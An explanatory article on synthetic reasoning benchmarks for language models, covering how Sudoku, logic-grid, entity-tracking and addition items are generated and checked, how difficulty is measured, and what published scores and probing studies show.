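# Sudoku, entity tracking and multi-digit addition as tests of reasoning in language models

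## What are synthetic reasoning benchmarks, and why are they used?

A synthetic reasoning benchmark is a test for language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, in which one computer program writes the questions and another marks the answers. The questions are small closed problems, such as filling in the blank cells of a Sudoku grid, tracking objects that move between boxes in a story, or adding two long numbers. A difficulty parameter in the generating program sets how hard the questions are. It might be the number of blank cells, moves in the story, or digits in each number.

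Researchers use such tests to compare models and to find the point at which a model starts to fail. Few of them care about Sudoku itself. They hope that scores are evidence about reasoning more widely, but it is still disputed whether they are.

### One item of each kind

In a 4×4 Sudoku, every row, every column and every 2×2 box must contain each of the digits 1 to 4 exactly once. Dots mark the blank cells:

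```
. . | . 1
. 3 | 4 .
----+----
2 . | . .
. . | . .
```

The top-left cell must be 4, because its row already has a 1, its column a 2 and its box a 3. The other eleven blanks can be filled by the same kind of elimination, and the puzzle has only one solution. Sudoku is a constraint puzzle, in which the solver looks for values that satisfy all the rules at once. On harder grids, the solver may have to guess and then backtrack, which means undoing a guess that led to a contradiction.

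An entity-tracking item is a story followed by a question. For example, an apple is in Box 1 and a clock is in Box 2. Someone moves the apple to Box 2, then removes the clock. The question is what Box 2 contains now, and the answer is the apple. No sentence states the final contents of Box 2, so the reader has to work them out from the changes. State tracking means working out the current state of something after a sequence of changes, and entity tracking is state tracking in ordinary language.

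The third item is the sum 2748 + 6253 = 9001. The units add to 11, which leaves 1 and carries 1. Including the carries, the tens and the hundreds each add to 10, so they carry 1 as well. Changing the final 3 of 6253 to a 1 changes every digit of the answer, from 9001 to 8999.

### The generator and the checker

Sudoku, entity-tracking and addition problems can all come from the same kind of system. *RLVE* (2025), which describes a way to train models on generated problems, defines such a system as a text template, a problem generator and a verifier, with a whole number for the difficulty level. In its sorting example, a higher level produces a longer list, and the verifier is a program that checks the model's answer.

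For a box story, the generator takes the number of boxes, the number of changes and a random seed, which is a starting number that determines every random choice. It fills the boxes, then repeatedly picks a legal change, updates a table of what is where, and writes the matching sentence. When the story is long enough, it reads the answer off the table. A sum is simpler because the computer just adds. Sudoku needs an extra step because a grid with too few clues has several solutions. For *NOLLI*, a set of 7,500 generated puzzles in English and Korean, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) ran a backtracking solver on their Sudoku grids and rejected every candidate without a unique answer.

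The simplest checker compares the model's final answer with a stored one. The score is exact-match accuracy, the share of items whose whole answer is correct. A model that answers 9011 to the sum above gets no more credit than one that leaves the answer blank. Exact matching is the usual practice beyond puzzles too. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that 81.3% used it at least in part.

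Comparing a response with a single stored answer works poorly for puzzles with many correct answers, such as placing queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another. *ReSyn* (2026) therefore pairs each question with a program that checks any proposed solution, and the same program can check every question of that type. *BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a solver to list all the valid solutions and accepts any of them. A program can also check each step of an attempt, as in *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (Waugh, 2026), which tests the board after every move and reports which rule, if any, the move broke.

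The difficulty parameter may not match how hard an item is for a model. In *Reasoning Core* (2026), a single "difficulty knob" raises the depth of a proof, the number of variables or the length of a plan, depending on the task. Choi and colleagues instead set difficulty by how often a reference model, Gemini 3 Flash, solved the items. They adjusted each generator until the model solved roughly 75% of the easy items, 50% of the medium ones and 25% of the hard ones. In 7 of their 15 puzzle types, the hard puzzles were no larger than the easy ones.

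A problem can also be easier than its stated difficulty. Juran, Kachler and Sileo (2026), in *Certify What You Plant*, audited FLD×2, a collection of logic problems whose generator builds a proof of a chosen length and then presents its premises as the problem. Problems labelled as five steps deep contained, on average, only about two steps that every proof must include. The count depends on which rules of inference are allowed, though adding rules can only lower it. *ArgGYM* (2026), a generated test of argumentation, describes its fifteen levels as increasing in structural richness, not as calibrated difficulty. The horizontal axis of a graph of accuracy against blanks or steps therefore shows a property of the generator, and graphs for different tasks share no common scale.

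### What a model does with an item

A language model reads and writes text in tokens. A token may be a word, part of a word or a few digits, so 9001 is one token for some models and several for others. Each run of the network, called a forward pass, produces one token. The model adds that token to the text and runs again.

Each forward pass goes through the same number of layers, however hard the question is. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring AI Reasoning* that in a single pass, a model can therefore carry out a set sequence of operations but struggles with a search whose length depends on the problem. Writing steps down can get around this limit, because each written step becomes input for the next pass. In multi-digit addition, for example, a model might write that 8 + 3 is 11 and that 1 carries, then read the carry back when it reaches the tens. These intermediate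 steps are called written reasoning, or chain of thought.

At first users had to prompt a model for written reasoning, with a few worked examples or an instruction such as "Let's think step by step". A reasoning model is trained to produce long written reasoning without being asked. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced an early and prominent one, o1, which the company trained by reinforcement learning, a method that strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the training in more detail. The Chinese company DeepSeek had its model attempt each question 16 times and rewarded attempts for ending in the correct answer and for keeping the reasoning between two markers, but not for the content of the steps. During training the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, while its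 written reasoning grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens.

Required output length is the number of symbols or moves a complete correct answer must contain. It is easy to confuse with reasoning length, which is the number of tokens the model generates before it answers. The sum 2748 + 6253 requires four digits of output, whether the model generates no tokens beforehand or five hundred. The small Sudoku requires twelve digits if the model must fill in the grid. Choi and colleagues ask only for the values of certain cells, so the answer is short even when it takes a lot of reasoning to find.

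In other puzzles the answer itself becomes very long. The Tower of Hanoi is a stack of disks that the solver must move to another peg, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks, the shortest solution has 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Srivastava and colleagues allow about 12 tokens per move, so 8 disks (255 moves) take 3,060 tokens and 10 disks (1,023 moves) take 12,276, not counting any reasoning. The reasoning and the answer commonly have to fit within one output limit. One issue in the dispute over accuracy collapse, the sudden fall of scores to near zero, is whether models fail at such puzzles or merely reach this limit.

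### Why researchers invent problems

Developers of these tests most often say they use them to avoid contamination, which is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. Models learn from text collected from the internet, and a published list of questions tends to end up in it. A high score may then reflect recall. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination*, count exact duplicates as contamination, along with lightly altered copies such as the same question with a sentence in front of it. Synthetic benchmarks help because a generator can produce a new test after the model's training has ended.

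The protection this gives depends on how many different items the generator can make. Srivastava and colleagues report more than 10¹⁵ possible items for each of their tasks. They calculate that the chance of an item having an exact copy in a training collection of fewer than 10¹² items is below one in a thousand. Very small puzzles and sums lack this protection, because there are only 288 completed 4×4 Sudoku grids and 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers. The large counts also include some items that differ only superficially. For example, the *BeyondBench* count for the Tower of Hanoi includes versions with different letters on the pegs, which all have the same solution.

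Researchers also disagree about whether a test should reward a general method learned from similar problems. Srivastava and colleagues think it should, and they claim protection only against memorised items. Nwadike and colleagues are less comfortable with that. They suggest that a model may have to reason about a problem if it has seen only three others of the same type, but may complete a familiar pattern if it has seen ten thousand.

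Synthetic benchmarks also let researchers control difficulty. A researcher can lengthen a sum from 4 digits to 40 without changing anything else about the question, which isn't possible with a history exam. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025), a library of more than 100 generators, separates the parameters that make a problem harder from those that change only its presentation, such as variable names. This lets experimenters vary one while holding the other fixed.

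Synthetic problems can be graded with a certainty that is rarely possible for essays or advice. Even human-written puzzles need someone else to verify their answers, and *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) relies on a community of people to do this for its 23,777 puzzles. When a program generates an entity-tracking problem and records what each box contains, the recorded answer is correct unless the program has a bug.

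Finally, most generated puzzles need little outside knowledge, so a failure is harder to blame on a missing fact. *Enigmata*, a suite of 36 generated tasks, describes its tasks as puzzles that people can solve without domain knowledge. Some *NOLLI* items are an exception because they require the Korean term for a distant relative. Every model that scored above 3% overall did worse on these items than on the ordinary Korean-language puzzles.

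### From bAbI to the puzzle suites

Artificial tasks are as old as neural networks, but the present tests began with *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering* (Weston, Bordes and colleagues, 2015). The paper, which came from Facebook, introduced twenty kinds of question known as the bAbI tasks. A simulation in the style of a text adventure game generated the stories, questions and answers together by moving characters between rooms and having them pick things up. In one example, John is in the playground and picks up the football, and the question is where the football is.

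Systems at the time learned each task from 1,000 examples and were tested on 1,000 new questions, with 95% accuracy needed to pass. A standard recurrent network averaged 49%. The best version of Weston and colleagues' own design averaged 93%, using training data that marked the relevant sentences. It scored only 36% on finding a path between rooms, which they attributed to the lack of a general search procedure.

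Later generators were designed to test narrower skills. RuleTaker (2020) and ProofWriter (2021) controlled the depth of a logical proof, and in 2023 Kim and Schuster published stories about objects in seven boxes to test entity tracking. Researchers also increasingly tested general models that were already trained, instead of training a new system for each task.

By 2025, suites of tasks had largely replaced single tasks. *BeyondBench* tested 101 models on 44 tasks. The *Reasoning Gym* and *Enigmata* suites were also meant for training, since a program that can check answers can also supply rewards for reinforcement learning. *SAT-RL* (2026) trains a model on one collection of generated puzzles and tests it on *Enigmata*. Such training complicates the argument for testing on fresh items, because a model may have been trained on thousands of Sudokus from the same generator even if the one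 in the test is new.

Scores on these suites soon go out of date. On the hard settings of *Reasoning Gym* in spring 2025, OpenAI's o3-mini had the highest score, 63.5%. In the *NOLLI* tests of August 2026, GPT-5.5 averaged 84.9% and Claude Opus 4.8 78.3%, while Llama-3.1-8B, a small older model, got 1.5%. The difference between the two sets of scores does not measure progress, because the puzzles differ and Choi and colleagues tuned the *NOLLI* puzzles to a model that did not exist in spring 2025.

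### Whether a narrow task can stand for a broad ability

Psychologists faced this problem long before anyone tested a language model, because nobody can observe intelligence or personality directly. They use the term construct validity for the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. Bean and colleagues break a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In GSM8K, a well-known collection of school mathematics problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is solving short word problems, and the metric is exact match.

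Under this scheme, the phenomenon that the box story measures could be called state tracking, understanding of texts, or reasoning, with the same task and metric each time. A broader label needs more evidence, but only 53.4% of the articles that Bean and colleagues reviewed offered any evidence of validity. Nwadike and colleagues add that a model may reach a correct answer through memory, association or an actual search, and that accuracy alone doesn't show which it used. They want researchers to check the written steps as well.

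Weston and colleagues wrote in 2015 that a system that solves their tasks is not necessarily close to full reasoning, but one that fails will probably also fail at real tasks that need the same kind of reasoning. The first claim still holds, but the second is now less certain, because a current model can fail for reasons that have little to do with the skill being tested, such as an awkward answer format, an output limit, or a ban on tools it would normally have. In the *BeyondBench* tests, the overall accuracy of GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of 2025, was 16.81% lower without tools than with them.

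## What makes a Sudoku or logic puzzle hard for a language model?

A solver can fill in a Sudoku cell by proving that only one digit fits, or by guessing a digit and seeing whether it leads to a contradiction. Much of a puzzle's difficulty depends on how much of it can be solved without guessing, which is hard to tell by looking at the grid. For a language model, the format of the puzzle and of the answer can also affect the difficulty.

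### Deduction and guessing

The simplest proof, which Sudoku players call a lone single, rules out every digit but one for a cell, as with the 4 in the top-left corner of the 4×4 grid shown earlier. Another kind, called a hidden single, shows that a digit can go in only one cell of a row, column or box. The top row of that grid is blank except for a 1 at the right-hand end, and the row below reads blank, 3, 4, blank. Judging by its own row, column and box, the third cell of the top row could be 2 or 3. But the top row needs a 3, and both cells to the left are in a box that already has one, so the third cell must be 3.

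A solver that missed the hidden single could still fill the cell by guessing. It would write 2, find that the top row had nowhere left for a 3, then backtrack once by erasing the 2 and writing 3. A solver that saw the hidden single would not need to backtrack, so the number of backtracks depends on the solver as well as the puzzle.

Players also use harder techniques, such as the naked pair. If two cells in a row can hold only the same two digits, no other cell in that row can hold either digit. Giannoulis, Pantis and Tzamos (2025), in *Teaching Transformers to Solve Combinatorial Problems through Efficient Trial & Error*, used only singles and guesses. They found that about 99.8% of randomly generated Sudokus can be solved with singles and at most one correct guess, though a solver may have to try several wrong guesses first.

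Giannoulis and colleagues gave random Sudokus to five language models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, and none solved a single puzzle. The three reasoning models took between four and nine minutes per puzzle. They failed to go back and revise wrong inferences, and often ended with contradictory grids. A small neural network that the researchers trained only on Sudoku solved 99% of the puzzles.

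### Ways of measuring difficulty

A Sudoku with more blank cells isn't necessarily harder, though blanks are the easiest thing to count. A 9×9 puzzle needs at least 17 clues to have a unique solution, so 17-clue puzzles have the most blanks, 64. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* that these puzzles are often easy. With so few clues, each has to contribute separate information, which tends to open many direct routes to the solution.

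A second measure is the size of the search space, the number of ways to fill the grid if the clues are ignored. It can distinguish puzzles that have the same number of blanks. In a logic grid puzzle, the solver uses clues to work out who lives in each of a row of houses, what they drink, what their hobby is and so on. With *N* houses, there are *N*! = *N* × (*N* − 1) × … × 1 ways to assign the drinks, and the same number for every other attribute. With *M* attributes, the size of the search space is therefore (*N*!)^*M*, the formula Lin, Le Bras and colleagues (2025) use in *ZebraLogic*. Three houses with four attributes and four houses with three attributes both give 12 cells to fill, but the first puzzle has 6⁴ = 1,296 possibilities and the second has 24³ = 13,824.

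The size of the search space doesn't reflect how quickly the clues rule out possibilities. A 17-clue Sudoku has 9⁶⁴ possible fillings, or about 10⁶¹, if any digit can go in any blank, but some of these puzzles can be solved without guessing. To account for the clues, researchers run a solving program and count how often it reaches a contradiction and has to undo a step. Lin and colleagues use Z3, a general-purpose logic solver, and average its conflicts over 32 runs. A puzzle with no conflicts usually needs only forward deduction. Wang and colleagues count the backtracks of tdoku, a Sudoku solver that uses deduction to reduce guessing. The two programs work differently, so 20 Z3 conflicts and 20 tdoku backtracks don't indicate the same difficulty.

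Puzzle setters and players judge difficulty more by the techniques a person needs, and their ratings can differ from all the other measures. Whether a shortcut is elegant or obscure makes no difference to a solving program, which may need only a few quick guesses to solve a puzzle where a person would have to spot something new.

### ZebraLogic and the size of the search space

*ZebraLogic* is a set of 1,000 logic grid puzzles, 40 for each combination of two to six houses and two to six attributes. Their search spaces range from 4 possibilities to about 10¹⁷. The generator fills in a grid at random, lists the clues that are true of it, and then removes clues one at a time, using a solver to check that only one solution remains. The puzzles average about ten clues.

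In one three-house example, the cook lives directly to the left of the milk drinker, so the milk drinker can't be in house 1. Another clue rules out house 2, so the milk drinker must be in house 3 and the cook in house 2. According to a third clue, the milk drinker is Eric. Arnold is not in house 1, so he must be in house 2, and Peter gets house 1. This puzzle can be solved without guessing, but in many of the larger ones the solver has to make an assumption and sometimes retract it.

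Lin and colleagues tested models from 2024 and January 2025. They showed each model one worked example and counted a puzzle as solved only if every cell was right.

| Puzzles solved (%) | Under 10³ possibilities | 10³ to 10⁶ | 10⁶ to 10¹⁰ | Over 10¹⁰ | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 97.2 | 92.1 | 78.0 | 42.5 | 81.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 98.4 | 95.7 | 73.5 | 28.5 | 78.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.7 | 28.9 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 36.2 |
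| Llama-3.1-405B | 81.3 | 22.5 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 32.6 |
| GPT-4o | 80.0 | 19.6 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 31.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.4 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 12.8 |

The small difference between o1 and DeepSeek-R1 may not mean much, because Lin and colleagues ran o1 three times and kept the best result. But the gap between these two reasoning models and the rest is far too large to come from picking the best run.

Larger models helped mainly on small puzzles. Going from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) doubled Llama's score in the easiest group, but only raised it from 0% to 1.5% in the third group. With 128 attempts per puzzle, GPT-4o got at least one right on 69.1% of the puzzles, against 31.7% with a single attempt, but using that gain requires a way to pick out the right attempt. A majority vote over 32 attempts raised the score only to 38.0%, and a vote over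 128 did no better. Choosing with a separate model trained to rate answers gave 33.9%. Even with perfect selection from 128 attempts, GPT-4o solved only 7.0% of the largest puzzles. Asking the model to look for mistakes in its own answer took the overall score to 33.0%, and asking a second time lowered it to 32.1%.

Most of the models struggled once a puzzle had more than about 10⁷ possibilities or led to more than 20 conflicts in the Z3 solver. These thresholds don't show which measure matters more, because larger grids tend to have more of both. Lin and colleagues call the decline a "curse of complexity" and suggest that it reflects inherent constraints on the models' reasoning. That suggestion calls for some caution, because o1, which wrote about ten times as much reasoning as GPT-4o, solved 42.5% of the largest puzzles, while Llama-3.1-405B solved none. The point at which accuracy falls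 had already moved a long way between these two generations of models, both now old.

### Sudoku-Extreme and Sudoku-Bench

Two collections of Sudokus from 2025 are hard in different ways. Wang and colleagues assembled Sudoku-Extreme from existing puzzles, including more than three million from lists that Sudoku enthusiasts regard as exceptionally difficult. The Sudoku solver Tdoku backtracked an average of 22 times per puzzle on this set. On Sudoku-Bench, a set of hand-made puzzles, it averaged 0.45 backtracks, so it usually solved them without undoing anything.

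*Sudoku-Bench* (Seely, Imajuku and colleagues, 2025) was designed to be very hard. Of its 100 puzzles, 15 are on 4×4 grids, 15 on 6×6 grids and 70 on 9×9 grids. Most are variants, with extra rules that the solver has to read and understand first. The hosts of *Cracking the Cryptic*, a YouTube channel about puzzles, selected 50 of the 9×9 puzzles, and the Japanese publisher Nikoli supplied 20 ordinary Sudokus. Tdoku is a program for ordinary Sudoku, so the figure of 0.45, which makes the benchmark seem trivial, probably describes Nikoli's puzzles and not the variants.

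Many variants start with few or no digits. The solver has to find an observation about how the rules interact that fixes the first digit, which players call the break-in. The puzzle *Ascension* starts with an empty grid. Some cells contain circles with arrows, and the digits along an arrow must add up to the digit in its circle. Cells a chess knight's move apart must hold different digits. These rules and the ordinary ones force the digits in five of the circles to increase from the lower left of the grid to the upper right. One of those five digits has to be large enough to be the sum of three digits and small enough to leave room for three larger ones, so it must be 6.

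An expert found this in about four and a half minutes and finished the puzzle in 35. The puzzle setters' community rates it as easy, at two stars out of five, and Seely and colleagues report that a constraint-solving program would also solve it easily. But none of the language models they tested made any progress. Gemini 2.5 Pro understood the rules but soon started guessing, which is hopeless when almost every cell is still open.

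The scores from May 2025 fell steeply with grid size. The models had no tools, and one attempt at each puzzle:

| Puzzles solved in one response (%) | 4×4 | 6×6 | 9×9 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (high effort) | 73.3 | 6.7 | 2.9 | 14.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.0 | 13.3 | 0.0 | 11.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 53.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 8.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 40.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 6.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (thinking) | 33.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.0 |
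| GPT-4.1 | 13.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 |

o3-mini's 2.9% is two puzzles out of 70. The models most often failed by confidently presenting a wrong solution. Some stopped without giving a solution, and some responded that the puzzle was missing information, perhaps because the Sudokus in their training data had at least 17 clues. Grid size only partly explains the fall, since the 9×9 puzzles also include those with the hardest break-ins.

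Sakana AI (2025), the Japanese company that created the benchmark, described models that fill most of a grid with plausible digits and then run into a contradiction, though the original mistake may have come much earlier. In a second version of the test, models committed to one or more digits per turn, and the run ended at the first wrong digit. Gemini 2.5 Pro placed an average of only 1.8 correct digits on the 9×9 grids before its run ended. Seeing the updated grid after each turn made little difference on the larger puzzles. Seely and colleagues take this as a sign that the models' main problem was finding the break-in.

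The 2025 scores are too close to zero to show which collection is harder for a language model, even though the two collections differ nearly fiftyfold in backtracks. The models that Wang and colleagues tested solved none of Sudoku-Extreme, and the best model solved two of the 9×9 puzzles in Sudoku-Bench.

Sudoku-Bench has since become more informative. In March 2026 The Aggregate Digest, a newsletter that follows benchmark results, listed GPT-5 at high effort as the leader on the 9×9 puzzles, with 25.7%, or 18 of the 70. This score combines results on variants and on the 20 ordinary Sudokus, so it is only weak evidence that GPT-5 had become good at finding break-ins.

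### Pencil Puzzle Bench and the value of checking moves

Waugh selected 300 puzzles for *Pencil Puzzle Bench*, 15 each of 20 kinds, from a Japanese community site where people share puzzles but seldom post solutions. The kinds include Sudoku and puzzles in which the solver shades cells, draws a loop or divides the grid into regions. Approximate Labs announced the benchmark on 2 March 2026 in *Pencil Puzzle Benchmark*, with results for 51 models.

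When the models had to give the whole solution in one response, the best scores were 27.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking and 27.0% for GPT-5.2 at its highest effort setting. GPT-5.2's score is partly due to technical limits, since 35% of its requests ran for more than an hour and then failed without returning an answer. It solved about 42% of the puzzles it did answer, though the failed requests may well have been for harder puzzles.

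In the other version of the test, the model makes moves, uses a program to check the board, and can start again. On the 84 puzzles GPT-5.2 tried both ways, this raised its score from 20.2% to 56.0%. With extended thinking on in both versions, Claude Opus 4.6 improved only from 28.6% to 33.3%. With it off, the model's score on 30 puzzles rose from 0% to 30%.

The checker can miss wrong moves because it only reports broken rules, and a wrong move may not break one. In the 4×4 example, a wrong 2 in the third cell of the top row repeats no digit in its row, column or box. A checker that looks for duplicates would accept it, leaving the solver to find the mistake later. Models that gained from checking still had to decide what to try next and how far to go back.

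Sudoku ranked in the middle of the 20 kinds of puzzle. GPT-5.2 solved the most Sudoku puzzles, 5 of 15 (33.3%), when Waugh counted both versions of the test. In a single response it scored 20.0%, which was also the highest of the 51 models according to The Aggregate Digest. Waugh ran each test only once, and with 15 puzzles, each success is worth 6.7 percentage points. GPT-5.2 solved every puzzle in Norinori, a shading type, but no model solved more than one of the 15 puzzles in three other kinds.

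Waugh also tested what predicts whether models solve a puzzle. The number of moves in the solution explained only 9% of the variation in solve rates, and the kind of puzzle explained 24%. How far an ordinary file-compression program could shrink the list of moves explained 38.5%. Waugh's explanation is that a compressible solution is repetitive, so a model that has part of it can continue the pattern, whereas an incompressible one needs a new decision at almost every step. This is a correlation across very different puzzles, and you can only calculate compressibility once you have the solution. Still, it suggests that counting moves or blanks is a poor way to set difficulty.

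These scores don't cover the more capable models released since March 2026. In August 2026, GPT-5.5 did far better on *NOLLI*, which also includes Sudoku, though on different puzzles and with shorter answers.

### A test that nearly every model failed

*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, April 2026) reports much worse results for Sudoku. The researchers tested six models on nine kinds of puzzle, each at five or more levels of difficulty. On Sudoku, only Kimi K2 Thinking and GPT-5 Pro passed Level 1, and no model passed any higher level. The other four models, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen Plus, failed at every level. Utsho and colleagues conclude that the models have trouble keeping a whole grid consistent.

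The failures at Level 1 are odd because the study describes this level as a check that a model understands the rules and the answer format, and all six models passed it on several other puzzles. Gemini 3 Pro also did well on graph colouring up to the middle levels. Graph colouring means assigning colours to points so that no two connected points match. Sudoku is a special case with 81 points and nine colours, though the study's graphs may have been much smaller. The study doesn't give the number of blanks at each Sudoku level, so it is hard to tell how easy Level 1 was.

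The format is a plausible cause of the difficulty. The prompt gave the grid as a string of 81 characters and required the answer in the same form. A cell and the one below it are nine characters apart in the string, and a model whose tokenizer combines several digits into one token has no direct access to the columns. If the model leaves out one digit, every later digit moves to the wrong cell. The grader rejected any answer that departed from the format, even if the reasoning was good.

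But GPT-5 Pro and Kimi K2 Thinking handled the format at Level 1, and the prompt was the same at every level, so something else must have stopped them at Level 2. It could have been the puzzles themselves or the token limit, which Utsho and colleagues did not raise for harder items. They classify the results at the higher levels as "collapse", meaning that the model returned no complete, readable answer within its token budget. A grid with two 7s in the same row would count as an ordinary failure instead. Because "collapse" includes answers that ran out of tokens and answers in the wrong format, the Sudoku results are poor evidence that the models could not keep the grid consistent.

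## What does an entity-tracking test measure?

An entity-tracking test checks whether a model can identify where things are after a series of changes. A model could answer correctly by keeping a record of the whole scene and updating it after every sentence, as the program that generates the items does. It could also do so by looking back for the few relevant sentences once it reaches the question.

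### The boxes task

*Entity Tracking in Language Models* (Kim and Schuster, 2023) introduced a seven-box test that much of the later work uses. Each story starts by listing the contents of the boxes, which hold about two objects each on average and never more than three. The objects come from a list of 100 ordinary nouns, such as book, rock and brain. Up to twelve operations follow, each of which puts a new object in a box, removes an object from a box, or moves an object from one box to another. The text then stops after words such as "Box 6 contains", and the model has to complete the sentence.

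Suppose Box 6 contains a glass and a knife, and Box 2 contains a guitar. Someone moves the glass from Box 6 to Box 4, then moves the guitar from Box 2 to Box 6. The right answer for Box 6 is the guitar and the knife, in either order. A missing or extra object makes the answer wrong. Kim and Schuster ask about each of the seven boxes before the first operation and after every operation, so a story with twelve operations yields 7 × 13 = 91 questions.

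The test uses boxes because general knowledge doesn't help a model guess what is in them. In a recipe, a model could use that knowledge to guess that the eggs end up in a bowl. The test also leaves out any instruction to empty a box, since a model could work out the box's contents from that instruction alone.

### Questions that need no tracking

Each operation changes at most two of the seven boxes, so early in a story most boxes still hold what they held at the start. A model can answer correctly about those boxes by copying from the opening description.

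Kim and Schuster showed how misleading this can be by reanalysing a 2021 experiment that used stories about seven beakers of coloured liquid. In that experiment, Li, Nye and Andreas trained a probe, a small classifier that tries to read a particular fact from a network's internal activity, and it gave the right contents for 75–76% of the beakers. But a baseline that ignores every update would score 62.7%, because that share of the beakers were in their initial state. Many of the others were empty, which can be inferred from an instruction to drain the beaker alone. These two easy kinds of case made up 87.6% of the data. The probe got 86.8% of them right, but only 3.1% of the rest.

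The boxes task has fewer easy questions, but enough to distort an overall score. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal, 2024) reports that Llama 7B answered 97.93% of questions correctly when no operation had affected the box, 4.34% when at least one had, and 28.67% overall. If *x* is the share of questions about untouched boxes, then 97.93*x* + 4.34(1 − *x*) = 28.67, which makes *x* about 26%. A program that always repeated the opening description would correctly answer all the questions about untouched boxes, plus any where a box had returned to its original contents. It would score at least about 26%, nearly as much as Llama 7B.

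The total number of operations in a story doesn't show how much tracking a question requires, because a story with twelve operations may never affect the box in the question. Kim and Schuster therefore report accuracy by the number of operations that affect that box. They also report boxes that ended with different contents separately from boxes that ended as they began. For the changed boxes, only one of the four models in their main comparison, a version of GPT-3.5, consistently beat a baseline that guesses among the objects mentioned with the box. After seven operations on a box, the GPT-3.5 model still got the contents exactly right more than 25% of the time. GPT-3 and the two Flan-T5 models mostly repeated the initial contents.

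### Does training on code help?

GPT-3.5 was trained on large amounts of code, and GPT-3 mainly on text. Kim and Schuster suspected that this explained the difference, since a model has to keep track of variables whose values change to write working programs.

In 2024, Kim and colleagues tested the idea by comparing openly available models with versions that had additional training on code. The code versions did clearly better for DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model and for Llama 2 with 13 and 70 billion parameters, but only slightly better for two smaller models. The best model, a 70-billion-parameter Code Llama tuned to follow instructions, scored 64.9% on questions where at least one operation affected the box. Extra training on mathematics did not consistently improve scores, but the comparison was uneven because one of the mathematics collections was about a hundredth the size of Code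 Llama's extra code.

All of these models are now old, and the importance of code may have depended on the test. Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, argue that the boxes task is closer to running a program than to reading. They wrote short stories in which someone tidies a room, and tested both language models and 48 people on them. People chose the right one of two continuations 89.0% of the time on the simplest stories and 76.0% on the hardest they saw. Pythia, a model from 2023, reached the human level with only 410 million parameters. Its training data was mostly ordinary text but included some code, so the result doesn't show that models can learn entity tracking without code.

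The tidying task is also much easier than the boxes task. A guess is right half the time. The question is where one object ended up, and the answer is in the last sentence that moves it. A question about a box's contents may require facts from several sentences.

### Accuracy by number of updates

Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar (2025), in *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models*, measured how accuracy changes with depth, their term for the number of updates before the question. One of their three tasks has three people, one holding an apple, one a banana and one nothing. Two at a time, they swap what they are holding, up to ten times, and the model has to say what one of them holds at the end. The researchers used 50 stories, with and without an instruction to write out the reasoning.

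| Correct answers (%) after | 0 swaps | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 100 | 62 | 45 | 31 | 38 |
| GPT-3.5, told to reason | 100 | 84 | 47 | 35 | 36 |
| Llama 3 8B | 100 | 50 | 44 | 28 | 36 |
| Llama 3 70B | 100 | 100 | 58 | 32 | 24 |
| Llama 3 70B, told to reason | 100 | 100 | 72 | 82 | 62 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 | 94 | 100 | 100 |
| Baseline that ignores every swap | 100 | 35 | 40 | 40 | 34 |

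All the models could interpret the question, since they were always right when there were no swaps. GPT-3.5 and the small Llama were close to the baseline after two swaps. Without written reasoning, the large Llama could track one swap, but by five it did no better than the baseline. When told to reason in writing, it stayed well above the baseline.

Unlike the other models, GPT-4o could track the swaps without the instruction, but Rezaee and colleagues conclude that it was reasoning in writing either way. Its responses got longer as the number of swaps rose, with a correlation of 0.85 without the instruction and 0.91 with it. Its score therefore isn't evidence about tracking without written steps.

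### Looking for the state inside the network

Tang, Zhao and colleagues studied the internal activity of language models, mainly CodeLlama-13B (13 billion parameters), during the boxes task (*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, 2026). Each story ended with words such as "Box 1 contains the", and they trained probes on the model's activity at the final "the", just before it has to name an object.

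They trained two main sets of probes. The global probes predicted which of the seven boxes, if any, held each of the 100 possible objects. These probes should have worked if the model had built up a record of the whole scene. The local probes predicted only whether each object was in the box named in the question. For objects mentioned in the story, the global probes were right less than 30% of the time, where chance is about 12%, and the local probes were right nearly 90% of the time, where chance is about 50%. Further probes could detect which objects the story had mentioned, so the model had kept some information about the other objects but had not organised it by box.

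The figure of 0.9 somewhat overstates the probes' accuracy, because most objects in a story are not in the box in question and a probe can score well by usually predicting "no". The local probes detected 63% of the objects that were in the box, and 57% of their positive predictions were correct. Tang and colleagues also tried to read a box's current contents earlier, at the point where an operation mentions the box's number. Probes there detected only 29% of the objects, and only 13% of their positive predictions were correct. If the model had been updating each box's contents as it read, those contents should have been easier to detect at that point.

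Tang and colleagues conclude that the model gathers the relevant facts from the story in parallel once it has the question. If it instead applied the changes in order across its layers, the box's earlier contents should have been readable in earlier layers than its final contents, but they found no such order. They found the same pattern in Llama-3.1-70B, a larger and more accurate model.

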